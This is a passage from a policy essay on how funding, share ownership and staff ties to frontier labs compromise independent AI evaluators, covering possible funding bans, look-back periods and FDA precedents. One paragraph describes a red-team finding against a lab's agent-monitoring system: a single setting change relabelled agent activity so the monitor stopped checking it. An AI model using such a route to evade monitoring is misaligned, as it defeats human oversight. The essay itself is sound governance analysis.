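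METR's website provides firmer evidence of a link to Tallinn. METR can't accept gifts made by frontier lab employees or at their direction, but its listed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, and Schmidt Sciences. Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same Anthropic round as Tallinn. Neither man is a lab employee, so METR can follow its stated rule on employee donations and still receive money from people who have invested in a lab it evaluates. (Tallinn is more open than most donors, having published his giving policies and yearly overviews since *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*.)

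Much more of this money is coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of its November share sale, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If evaluators received one-thousandth of the founders' pledge, they would get $112 million, about five times Epoch's October grant.

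Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent, but its employees' donations may make that harder. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky has acknowledged these employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to review the company. When the article appeared in early 2026, the safety nonprofits Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees. METR's policy then ruled out donations from company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, though METR said it was stricter in practice. Its current rule covers all frontier lab employees, so at least one evaluator can afford to turn these gifts down.

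### What a map of the links can show

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) drew an interactive map of these connections in November. It centres on the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely between all three.

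One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a researcher at a university centre with effective altruist funding, and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI safety. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.) Another example is a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

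The second link is between evaluators, rather than between an evaluator and a lab. A regulator may want two evaluations whose mistakes are unrelated, but organisations that share advisers, donors and ideas may miss the same problems. A funding ban wouldn't prevent that, but a regulator could choose a second evaluator that doesn't share those ties with the first.

Bak-Coleman calls the map incomplete and says he used AI extensively to build it. It is best used as a list of leads, because a connection between two organisations doesn't establish how much money passed between them or whether anyone used that money to influence a finding. A job that ended years ago also matters much less than a grant that pays half of this year's salaries.

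He expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than intentions, and that the public has to be able to see the evaluators as independent. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded their evaluators.

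The reply is stronger for shares that someone has sold. A donor who sold everything last year won't lose money if the lab's next model fails a test. Giving the shares away removes the donor's personal profit, but the charity that receives them still gains when the lab does well. If that charity funds evaluators, their future income depends partly on the lab's share price. Outsiders can't check whether this is true in Moskovitz's case, because the nonprofit is anonymous.

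Appearances are a poor basis for a ban, though they matter for public trust. If a past investment always looks bad, a donor can never fix the problem by selling, and an evaluator can never become eligible while keeping that donor. The oil comparison is also inexact, because Philip Morris itself had promised the money in the tobacco case that WHO objected to, whereas Moskovitz and Tallinn are individuals who fund many causes and are free to criticise the labs. Moskovitz has publicly called on Anthropic to slow down.

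Critics disagree about which way Coefficient's money exerts influence. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of declining to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Smith notes that Coefficient's critics in the industry think it overstates AI's dangers. A regulator that wanted to discount only the results a donor would like would therefore struggle to identify them.

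*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes how effective altruists made AI safety a priority, some of them joined AI companies and became rich, and their wealth now funds the organisations that oversee those companies. This could shape the evidence even if no donor tries to protect a lab, because donors may back people who think as they do. That would resemble the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team described in social media research. A ban on indirect funding would reduce this effect, but evaluators who had absorbed the same ideas at university would still be eligible.

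### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations faced these questions in 2026, after its 40-member scientific panel on AI released its first report. The United Nations had presented the panel as "fully independent". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel had not shown this. It had named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts or conditions. It had also published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. (Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

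*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in September by the news site Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the site exposed ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. That acknowledgement is significant because the UN had called the panel fully independent, but it doesn't establish that any donor influenced the panel's findings.

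Before the UN created its scientific panel on AI, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended appointing experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government". Even if the UN had followed this advice strictly, it could still have appointed a professor whose research money came from a foundation endowed by an early Anthropic investor. A regulator that cares about such indirect ties has to ask about them specifically.

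A regulator also has to decide who sees the declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues compare three approaches. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the UN's climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour publication, together with a committee that can make members step aside.

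Even if a panel's members have no ties to AI companies, the evidence it uses may not be independent of those companies. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warned about safety assessments by developers, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its own claims about what AI can do.

### Staff who have worked for a lab, or might

While METR was assessing Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman found this in the disclosures METR published with the assessment. AEF-1 includes a question about whether staff "simultaneously work for" the lab or its direct competitors. METR answered no, which was accurate because the evaluator was only discussing a job.

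METR deserves credit for reporting something that this question didn't cover. But even with the disclosure, readers could only guess whether the job talks had affected the evaluator's judgement. That possibility was harder to dismiss because METR published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when an offer that included shares could have been especially attractive. There is no evidence that the talks changed the assessment.

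Taking the evaluator off the assignment would have removed most of the conflict. US federal employees already can't work on a matter that affects a company's finances while they are negotiating a job with that company. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to evaluators and require them to report job talks within a few days.

If evaluators had to step aside whenever a lab offered them a job, a lab could remove a demanding evaluator by making an offer. The federal ethics rules avoid this by not requiring employees to step aside over an unsolicited approach that they turn down. The regulator could also forbid labs to recruit from an evaluation team until the team has finished its report.

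Evaluators are more likely to have worked for an AI company in the past than to be in talks about a job with one. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a May 2026 report that assessed OpenAI, among others. METR didn't mention the earlier job in its AEF-1 checklist for the report. In another case, someone consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, was listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

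The consultant's case raises two concerns. One is loyalty to a former client, which would apply to any OpenAI model. The other, that people tend to defend work they helped to do, depends on what each job involved. If the consultant had advised OpenAI on persuasion and then tested how the model responds to people in mental distress, the overlap might be small, but a rule about former employers would treat this the same as someone testing safeguards they had helped build.

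Former employees who still own lab shares should sell them before evaluating the lab, but some may not be able to. If the limits on sales by Anthropic employees also apply to people who have left, an evaluator who used to work there might be unable to sell most of their shares until spring. They should not work on Anthropic evaluations until then, even if they left years ago.

Relatives need a more limited rule. A spouse's shares affect the household almost as much as the evaluator's own, and a partner's job at the lab creates both a financial and a personal reason to be lenient. But many other relationships could also create conflicts. Coefficient's staff also have to consider close friends and mentors. Gyges argues that METR's social ties to lab employees might force it to recuse itself if it followed the independence rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict if they had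 lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

Friendship is too vague to verify, so a funding ban should not depend on it. The regulator could keep an evaluator's employees off an evaluation if their partner or another close relative works for the lab or owns its shares, and require employees to declare other close relationships. It should not exclude the whole organisation, because if one of 40 employees is married to a lab engineer, the other 39 can still do the work.

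### What a longer look-back buys

A look-back period is how long a past tie counts against an evaluator. These periods vary widely across existing rules, partly because some rules exclude people with past ties and others only require them to report the ties.

| Rule | Period | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel on AI | None | Only current jobs and contracts can disqualify |
| US federal employees | 1 year | Normally stay off matters involving a former employer |
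| EU regulation on experts who test models | At least 1 year | The European Commission weighs past contracts |
| European Medicines Agency | 3 years | Former drug company staff can't work on that company's products |
| Authors in the journal PNAS | 4 years | Disclose the tie |
| European Food Safety Authority | 5 years | Declare the tie |

Bak-Coleman cites the PNAS figure to criticise AEF-1 for not asking about recent jobs. The figure gives strong support for requiring disclosure but little support for a four-year ban, because PNAS still publishes authors who declare ties. A regulator that combined the longest period from one field with the strictest penalty from another would have a rule that neither field uses.

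The right length for a cooling-off period depends on what the regulator is worried about. A 12-month period would stop an evaluator from qualifying as independent the day after a lab contract ends, or from alternating between paid work for a lab and "independent" tests of its models within the same year. Labs release new models every few months, so someone who left a lab a year ago will usually be testing a model they didn't help build, though they may still be judging a training method or safety framework they helped develop.

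Extending the period from 12 to 36 months mainly protects against lingering loyalty. It is unclear how much it would help, because nobody appears to have measured how quickly loyalty to a lab fades. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, people came to favour their side within a single session, but the experiments couldn't show how long the effect lasts. A 36-month period counted back from today would begin in December 2023. The labs have grown so much since then that it would probably cover most of the people who have ever left one. The Future of Life Institute proposes barring ties from the last 12 months and weighing those from the two years before, which is a reasonable compromise.

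Restrictions on two kinds of tie shouldn't expire after a set period. Shares create a conflict for as long as someone holds them. And a person who designed a lab's safeguard shouldn't assess it while the lab still uses it, however long ago they left.

A cooling-off period makes an evaluator's staff wait before joining a lab they have evaluated. A twelve-month wait would make a lab job less useful as a reward, since the lab would have to make the offer much later and might no longer need the person. The wait is harder to enforce than a look-back. Many labs and evaluators are in California, where employment contracts generally can't stop someone from joining another company, so an evaluator couldn't add the wait to its contracts. A law could instead forbid labs to hire the person during that period.

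The regulator might also cancel an evaluation if its lead author joined the lab within a year. US audit rules are similar: an audit firm can lose its independence when a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client. The regulator should cancel only favourable results, because otherwise a lab could erase a critical report by hiring its author.

### Writing the rule

The drafter has to decide whether each tie counts against the whole organisation or only the people involved. Funding should usually count against the organisation, because it pays everyone. Past jobs, relatives and personal shares should usually count against only the individual. But if the individual is a director or senior manager, these ties should count against the organisation, because senior people can influence a report without being on the study team. For example, if the executive director owns shares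 in the lab, changing who works on the study doesn't remove the conflict.

A ban on indirect funding also needs a minimum threshold. Suppose a foundation supplies half of an evaluator's $10 million annual budget and holds 30% of its assets in one lab's shares. If an alarming report cut the share price by 10%, the foundation would lose 3% of its assets. If it then reduced its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose $150,000 a year. With a foundation that held only 1% of its assets in the lab, the evaluator would lose $5,000 a year. Either foundation could also withdraw its whole $5 million in anger, but only the first would have a strong financial reason to do so.

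A rule could count a donor only if it provides more than, say, 10% of the evaluator's budget and has either more than 5% of its assets in a lab or a direct holding above $10 million. The exemption for diversified funds should apply to donors too, because many ordinary endowments will own a little of Anthropic through such funds now that it trades publicly. The rule should combine gifts from foundations that the same person controls, because a large donor could otherwise split one grant into six small ones.

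The regulator should average income over several years. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when Redwood spent $2.9 million. A donor who gave $20,000 that year would have supplied about 90% of its revenue but covered less than 1% of its spending.

Evaluators could also limit how much they depend on one donor without giving up that donor's money. GiveWell (2017) caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. This precedent comes from the same group of funders, but GiveWell recommends charities to many donors, and an evaluator with only four or five would find a 20% cap much harder to meet.

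Whoever writes the ban must also decide how many steps back to trace the money. Checking only the immediate donor would miss gifts through donor-advised funds, in which a charity legally owns the money but a donor recommends where it goes. METR's rule covers these gifts by including donations made "at the direction of" lab employees. A pooled fund is different if its own staff choose the grants and no single contributor can block them. The regulator could trace money to a pooled fund's contributors only when one person supplies more than a quarter of the fund.

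The simplest ban would stop at the donor and the main source of the donor's wealth. Each further step adds people with less influence on the evaluator and less reason to answer the regulator's questions.

Verification is difficult in the United States because charities report their large donors to the tax authorities but usually don't have to publish the names. A regulator that demanded the names could also face a constitutional challenge. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names, partly because the state collected far more names than it used. A narrower rule would have a better chance, such as one that applied only to evaluators that want their work to count as independent, and only to donors above the threshold.

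Evaluators could certify their own funding each year, with penalties for false statements, and the regulator could check a random sample. Large donors would have to confirm whether they hold lab shares. If a donor refused, the regulator could assume it does. That assumption would cover anonymous vehicles such as the nonprofit that received Moskovitz's stake. An evaluator that asked a donor the right questions and got a false answer should lose its eligibility from then on, but shouldn't face a penalty.

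The rule must also say how an evaluator becomes eligible again and when the look-back period starts. Suppose a lab pays a three-year grant of $3 million in advance. If a 12-month look-back period began on the day of payment, the evaluator would regain eligibility with about $2 million of the lab's money still to spend. The period should start when the evaluator has spent the money or returned the rest. A personal conflict can end sooner, when someone else takes over the work.

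### One evaluator under three bans

A hypothetical evaluator with a budget of $10 million has tested a model from Lab A. It gets 8% of its budget, or $800,000, as compute credits from Lab B, a rival. Its main donor owns shares in Lab A. The lead author of its report left Lab A 20 months ago and has sold all their shares.

| Tie | Narrow ban | Middle ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute credits from Lab B | Allowed | Disqualifying | Disqualifying |
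| Main donor's shares in Lab A | Allowed | Allowed | Disqualifying |
| Lead author's old job at Lab A | Allowed | Allowed | Disqualifying |
| Result | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Wait if every tie ended today | None | 12 months | 36 months |

The narrow ban covers none of the three ties. The middle ban excludes the report only because of the credits, since the author's job falls outside its 12-month look-back and it doesn't cover donors. Under the broad ban, any one of the three ties would be enough to exclude the report.

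If the report favours Lab A, the middle ban excludes it for the wrong reason. A rival's credits give the evaluator little reason to go easy on Lab A, and might even make the evaluator harsher. The donor's shares are a much better reason for doubt. Yet the evaluator could satisfy the ban by giving up the credits and waiting a year, while keeping the same donor. It would also have to replace $800,000 of computing, and the main donor is the obvious person to ask. The ban could therefore make the evaluator more dependent on someone who profits when Lab A does well.

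The broad ban covers the donor, but its penalty is severe. Even if the evaluator gave up the credits, replaced the donor and put someone else in charge of the report tomorrow, it would be ineligible until late 2029. Many small organisations couldn't survive that long without work that regulators would accept, so they would have little reason to make these changes.

Applying a rule built from the thresholds above would require more facts. If $500,000 of the credits paid for tests, the remaining $300,000 would be 3% of the budget, below the 5% cap suggested earlier for general use. The author could stay on the project with a disclosure, unless the report covered something they had worked on at Lab A. The regulator would then count the favourable report if the donor owned Lab A's shares only through an index fund, but not if those shares made up 30% of the donor's assets.

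If the donor sold a large direct holding, the evaluator could qualify for its next report without a waiting period, because the donor would no longer gain from a favourable result. If the evaluator had instead found Lab A's model dangerous, the donor's shares would make that finding more credible, and the regulator would want to examine the credits from Lab B more closely.

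## How much expertise would a ban cost?

A ban deprives a regulator of findings that only the excluded evaluators would have made. The size of this loss depends on how many organisations can do the work and how soon others could take over. Demand for evaluators is growing. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outsiders, although Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's science and independence.

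### The size of the pool

Nobody keeps an official register of evaluators. The EU's AI Office invited 20 organisations to its July workshop, and the AI Evaluator Forum has 12 members, but a regulator would have fewer to choose from for any particular job. SecureBio, for example, specialises in biological risks and couldn't simply take over the investigation of a hacking incident.

The pool of evaluators is smallest for work inside labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes only two such assessments before the autumn of 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Because METR took part in both assessments, a ban that covered it would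 have excluded the evidence from both.

Other evaluators have since started similar work, and Anthropic said in October that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Adding Hugging Face would widen the pool of evaluators, but Google and Amazon both invested in the company in 2023. If Google has kept its stake, a middle ban would exclude Hugging Face, because Google's parent company owns a frontier lab.

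METR names at least 27 technical staff on its website, and six people from METR now work inside Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each lab to host several evaluation organisations. If five labs each hosted two teams of six, this work alone would require 60 evaluators, more than twice METR's listed technical staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends that evaluators stay in the labs continuously, and suggests rotating them so that they don't grow too close to a lab's employees. Both measures would require more people.

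Governments and evaluators also hire from each other. Conrad Stosz, now head of governance at Transluce, is a former acting director of CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. He spoke at the Forum's launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*.

### Pay and computing

METR's fundraising post, *FYI*, described team growth as the main limit on its research. METR had to compete with labs for staff and could hire only as fast as it raised money.

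Competing for evaluators has become expensive. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) quotes a METR advertisement for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. Ottenheimer, a critic of METR, mocks the figure, but someone with those skills could probably earn as much at a lab and also get shares, which a nonprofit can't offer. If the 60 embedded evaluators each earned the midpoint of that range, their salaries would total about $29 million a year. The real cost might be lower, since the advertised job was for a specialist.

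Computing adds a lot to the cost. METR's investigation at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI had donated, Ottenheimer notes, which is about a year's pay at the bottom of the advertised range. METR also lost about $600,000 worth of credits when attackers stole one of its access keys, and it didn't notice for weeks. A model developer had given METR those credits for free, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. An evaluator that paid for its own tokens would probably have noticed sooner, but it couldn't have run nearly as many tests.

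Evaluators face limits on time and access even when labs supply the models. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Good test material can also be expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder hacking test built on unpublished software vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

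### What governments could take over

Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest public replacement for the evaluators a ban would exclude. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, started with much less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, enough to pay about 20 people at the midpoint of METR's advertised range, with nothing left for computing. Both institutes may have grown since, but neither can match private pay. The British institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 in 2025, and most US federal salaries are capped at around $200,000.

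NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, has renamed and expanded its AI consortium, set up six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and invited more organisations to join. METR is already a member, so its ideas could still shape the government's own methods even if a regulator barred its reports.

Britain also belongs to a ten-member international network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation. Members met in Seoul in 2026 to compare tools and discuss the difficulties of testing AI agents (AISI, 2026). But not all of them can test a model from start to finish, so a regulator that lost METR couldn't count on all ten as replacements. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined every member's role in the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated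 material into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show it running a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

### METR and Transluce under the three bans

METR and Transluce belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, and their own funding pages show how each ban would affect them.

| Evaluator | Narrow ban | Middle ban | Broad ban | What its page doesn't state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
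| METR | Accepted, if it owns no lab shares | Refused for its free tokens | Refused for its free tokens | Whether METR owns lab shares, what the tokens are worth, which donors own lab shares |
| Transluce | Accepted | Refused once it uses OpenAI's free computing | Refused for that computing and for donations from lab employees | Its 2026 income so far, the sources of the other 62% of its 2025 revenue |

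Regulators would lose the most expertise by moving from a narrow ban to a middle one. METR has received tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so giving up one company's tokens wouldn't make it eligible. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and the middle ban would exclude it only because it received free computing for its OpenAI assessment.

The narrower ban would already exclude METR and Transluce, but the broad ban would make it much harder for them to return. METR could return from the narrower ban by buying its own tokens and waiting out a 12-month look-back. Under the broad ban, it would have to wait 36 months and also find out which of its donors own shares in a lab. Transluce would need to replace the 38% of its 2025 revenue that came from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. That figure may understate its dependence, because Transluce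 counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave. The 38% would exclude a donation from someone who had left Anthropic the month before and still owned its shares.

The Forum's other ten members may depend on labs more or less than METR and Transluce do, so these two results can't show how many of the twelve would remain eligible under a ban. The Forum's AEF-1 standard wouldn't show this either. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator can meet the standard while its donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Before adopting a broad ban, a regulator would have to ask each evaluator about its donors' stakes in AI companies and count how many evaluators would still be eligible.

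Read literally, the middle ban would also exclude nearly every other outsider who tests models before release, possibly including government institutes, because they normally use the models for free. If the ban exempted test tokens, as suggested earlier, Transluce would pass, but METR might still fail because of the tokens it uses for general research.

### Does a small pool justify accepting the ties?

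*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier lab would probably be "both impractical and undesirable" because so few people have the relevant expertise. It proposes instead that evaluators disclose their conflicts and manage them in proportion to their seriousness.

The argument is persuasive when applied to past jobs. Some of the flaws METR found at Anthropic would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's activity so that the monitoring system no longer checked it. Someone who had built similar systems would be more likely to think to try that.

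But the argument is about people's past connections, and it gives much less support to organisations that take lab money now. The same paper says evaluators should at least avoid significant commercial ties with the labs they assess and any payment that depends on their findings. The argument therefore counts against the broad ban's 36-month look-back for former lab employees, but hardly at all against a narrow ban.

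Others think the dependence causes the shortage. If labs decide who gets access, only organisations they are willing to admit can gain experience. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short testing windows and limited connections result from evaluators' need to stay on good terms with the companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* makes a similar argument about evaluation in Africa. In the 12 projects it studied, local researchers who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data and model access never had more than partial independence. More free credits wouldn't have changed that, because the provider could still withdraw them.

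On this view, a shortage of independent evaluators is a reason to fund more of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund them, since safety claims now rest on tests run by AI companies or vendors they choose. The argument is sound over several years, because donors and governments have little reason to create alternatives if a regulator always accepts conflicted evidence when nothing else exists.

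New money could replace a lab's credits within weeks, but it can't quickly produce people who have spent years studying how labs train and monitor their models. Outsiders can learn some of this only inside a lab, so a government would also have to require labs to let new evaluators in.

The harm from the gap depends on how biased the excluded evaluators were. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an experienced evaluator with a minor tie misses 20% of unsafe models, while a newcomer with no ties misses 35% because it doesn't know where to look. Among 200 unsafe models, replacing the first evaluator with the second would let through 30 more. If the experienced evaluator had a serious tie and missed 60%, the same replacement would catch 50 more. A ban that covers only serious ties is therefore more likely to be worthwhile, even when the replacements are less skilled.

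### Barring effective altruists as well

Some politicians and commentators have a different objection, that too many current evaluators belong to the effective altruism movement or take its money. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies, and that critics have singled out individuals at METR for their ties to both the companies and the movement. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and close-knit.

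*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, is more hostile. It compares AI evaluators to the disinformation experts whom the group accuses of censoring social media. It objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US government. An opinion on immigration is poor evidence that someone would misjudge a hacking test. The complaint about RAND is odd in a debate about independence from AI companies, because public money is the most obvious alternative to company money.

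Bak-Coleman makes the objection more carefully, by applying a test from METR's own policy to the whole network of evaluators and donors. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman doubts that the network would pass. People who joined the field because they fear AI may also be too quick to see danger.

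A regulator can write a rule about donors, since an evaluator's accounts show who pays it. A rule about membership in a movement would be much harder to apply, because effective altruism has no membership list and many people agree with some of its ideas. In the United States, an agency that excluded people for their beliefs or associations would probably face a constitutional challenge.

If a regulator barred both groups, it would be left mainly with government institutes, some university researchers and commercial contractors. Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy & Technology as one Forum member outside the effective altruist network. People with other concerns also signed the Forum's letter on embedded evaluators, such as Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. But signing a letter doesn't mean that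 someone has the staff and equipment to test a frontier model.

Contractors do have staff, and Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many evaluations omit important measures, such as how often a model writes insecure software. But Booz Allen earns nearly all of its revenue from the US government, so anyone who distrusts RAND because of its federal funding should distrust Booz Allen more. Contractors may also install or resell the labs' models, which would give them the same problem as Accenture.

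Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. A narrow ban might allow this, because a rival lab takes no money from the lab it is judging. The rival would have the expertise, but also an obvious reason to find fault.

A regulator that barred both groups would also lose the benefit that Milgrom and Roberts found in hearing from parties with opposed interests. An evaluator that worries too much about AI could balance one that worries too little, if the regulator reads both. This works poorly when donors who have invested in a lab also fund the people who fear it, so a regulator would need to look for evaluators whose interests really differ.

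### The FDA's experience with conflicted advisers

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, has faced the same choice between independence and expertise for decades. Its advisory committees, made up largely of outside doctors and scientists, vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency doesn't have to follow the votes but usually takes them seriously. An adviser with a financial interest in the outcome needs a waiver to take part.

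In 2005, 32 FDA advisers considered whether a group of painkillers posed too great a risk to the heart. They voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on the market and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The New York Times reported that ten of the advisers had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. Nine of those ten had voted for each drug. Without the ten, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. Despite the committee's votes, the FDA had Bextra withdrawn within two months, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

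That meeting seems to have been unusual. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. About 28% of the advisers and voting consultants had disclosed a conflict, and only about 1% had stepped aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but it wouldn't have reversed any of the results.

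*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined individual votes by nearly 1,400 advisers between 1997 and 2011. Advisers with no financial ties voted for the drug's maker about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those with ties only to that company. Those who sat on the maker's advisory board and no other company's voted for the maker about 84% of the time. Advisers with ties to several competing companies showed no bias towards the maker.

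If AI evaluators behave like these advisers, the middle ban is too broad in one respect. It would treat an evaluator that has done small jobs for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as conflicted on every model, even though that evaluator might be less biased than one with a single client. The comparison is imperfect because advisers with many ties may have been more prominent experts with reputations to protect.

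Lurie's result is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because a committee of a dozen people dilutes one lenient member's vote, while a regulator may have only one thorough evaluation of a frontier model. If so, an 11-point increase in the chance of a favourable verdict would directly affect the decision. Removing advisers' votes from the count also doesn't account for how their comments before the vote may have swayed other members.

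Congress limited the FDA's waivers in 2007. The cap tightened every year until the permitted rate was 25% below its 2007 level, and the FDA had to publish each waiver before the meeting. In 2008 the agency also issued guidance that generally excluded advisers with more than $50,000 in relevant financial interests. Agency officials later complained that seats had become harder to fill, and Congress removed the cap in 2012.

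The cap on waivers probably didn't cause the vacancies, because the FDA granted far fewer waivers than the law allowed, and seats stayed empty after the cap ended. The agency's guidance, slow vetting and the prospect of public disclosure are more likely causes. An AI regulator should therefore plan to recruit and vet people quickly, whichever ban it chooses.

Excluding conflicted advisers can still lower the quality of a committee. A 2007 study that the FDA commissioned from Eastern Research Group found that advisers with waivers tended to have more expertise, judged by measures such as their publications, than those who didn't need one. An AI regulator would have at best a few hundred people to choose replacements from, while the FDA could choose from a very large number of doctors and medical researchers.

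### Waivers, phase-in periods and non-voting roles

A waiver lets a regulator make an exception to a general ban when it can't get the evidence elsewhere. METR is a good candidate, because the free tokens it gets from AI companies are a fairly weak financial tie and few other evaluators have its experience inside labs. The regulator could publish the waiver before the evaluation starts, list the other evaluators it approached and limit the waiver to that evaluation. It should not grant a waiver to an evaluator that owns shares in the lab, since the evaluator can sell the shares instead.

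The figures from before 2007 suggest how easily exceptions can become routine. A numerical cap on waivers would be a clumsy remedy in such a small field. If a regulator received 20 evaluations a year and could grant waivers for 10% of them, it could make only two exceptions, even if METR were the only qualified evaluator for three urgent cases. It would probably be better to require a senior official to sign each waiver and explain publicly why no one else could do the work. The regulator should also check whether the lab caused the shortage by refusing access to other evaluators.

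A phase-in period gives evaluators time to change their funding before the ban takes full effect. The Future of Life Institute, for example, proposes ignoring past jobs until August 2028. A funding ban could first cover shares in the lab being evaluated and payments from it, then extend to general compute credits a year later. It could cover donors last, since evaluators need time to find out what their donors own and replace the money if necessary.

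Labs benefit from delaying a ban if the existing evaluators are lenient, and evaluators benefit if the current funding pays their salaries. Both could argue every year that the field wasn't ready. A fixed start date would prevent this, but it could leave the regulator with nobody qualified to test for, say, biological risks. The law could instead set a date and allow a single extension for any area with fewer than three eligible evaluators. The regulator would have to publish the number of eligible evaluators in each area every year, which would also help donors decide where to spend their money.

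Non-voting roles let experts with conflicts of interest contribute without deciding the result. Many FDA committees have included an industry representative who could join the discussion but not vote, although the agency said in 2025 that it would limit company employees' membership where the law allowed. An AI regulator could have a conflicted evaluator run the tests and hand over all the records, then ask government staff or an evaluator without ties to judge whether the model is safe enough. Two people can review records that a team of six took months to produce, so dividing the work this way would make good use of the few people still eligible under a strict ban.

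The arrangement protects the conclusion better than it protects the testing, because the records might not show that the conflicted team gave up on a task too early. The reviewers would need to set a minimum number of attempts before testing began, and keep enough access to the model to continue where the first team stopped.

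## How can evaluators be paid without depending on AI companies?

If AI companies can't fund evaluators, someone else must, and that funder may also gain influence over the evaluators. Any alternative has to specify who pays, who chooses the evaluator and who can stop the payments. The best test of such an alternative comes from pollution control in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

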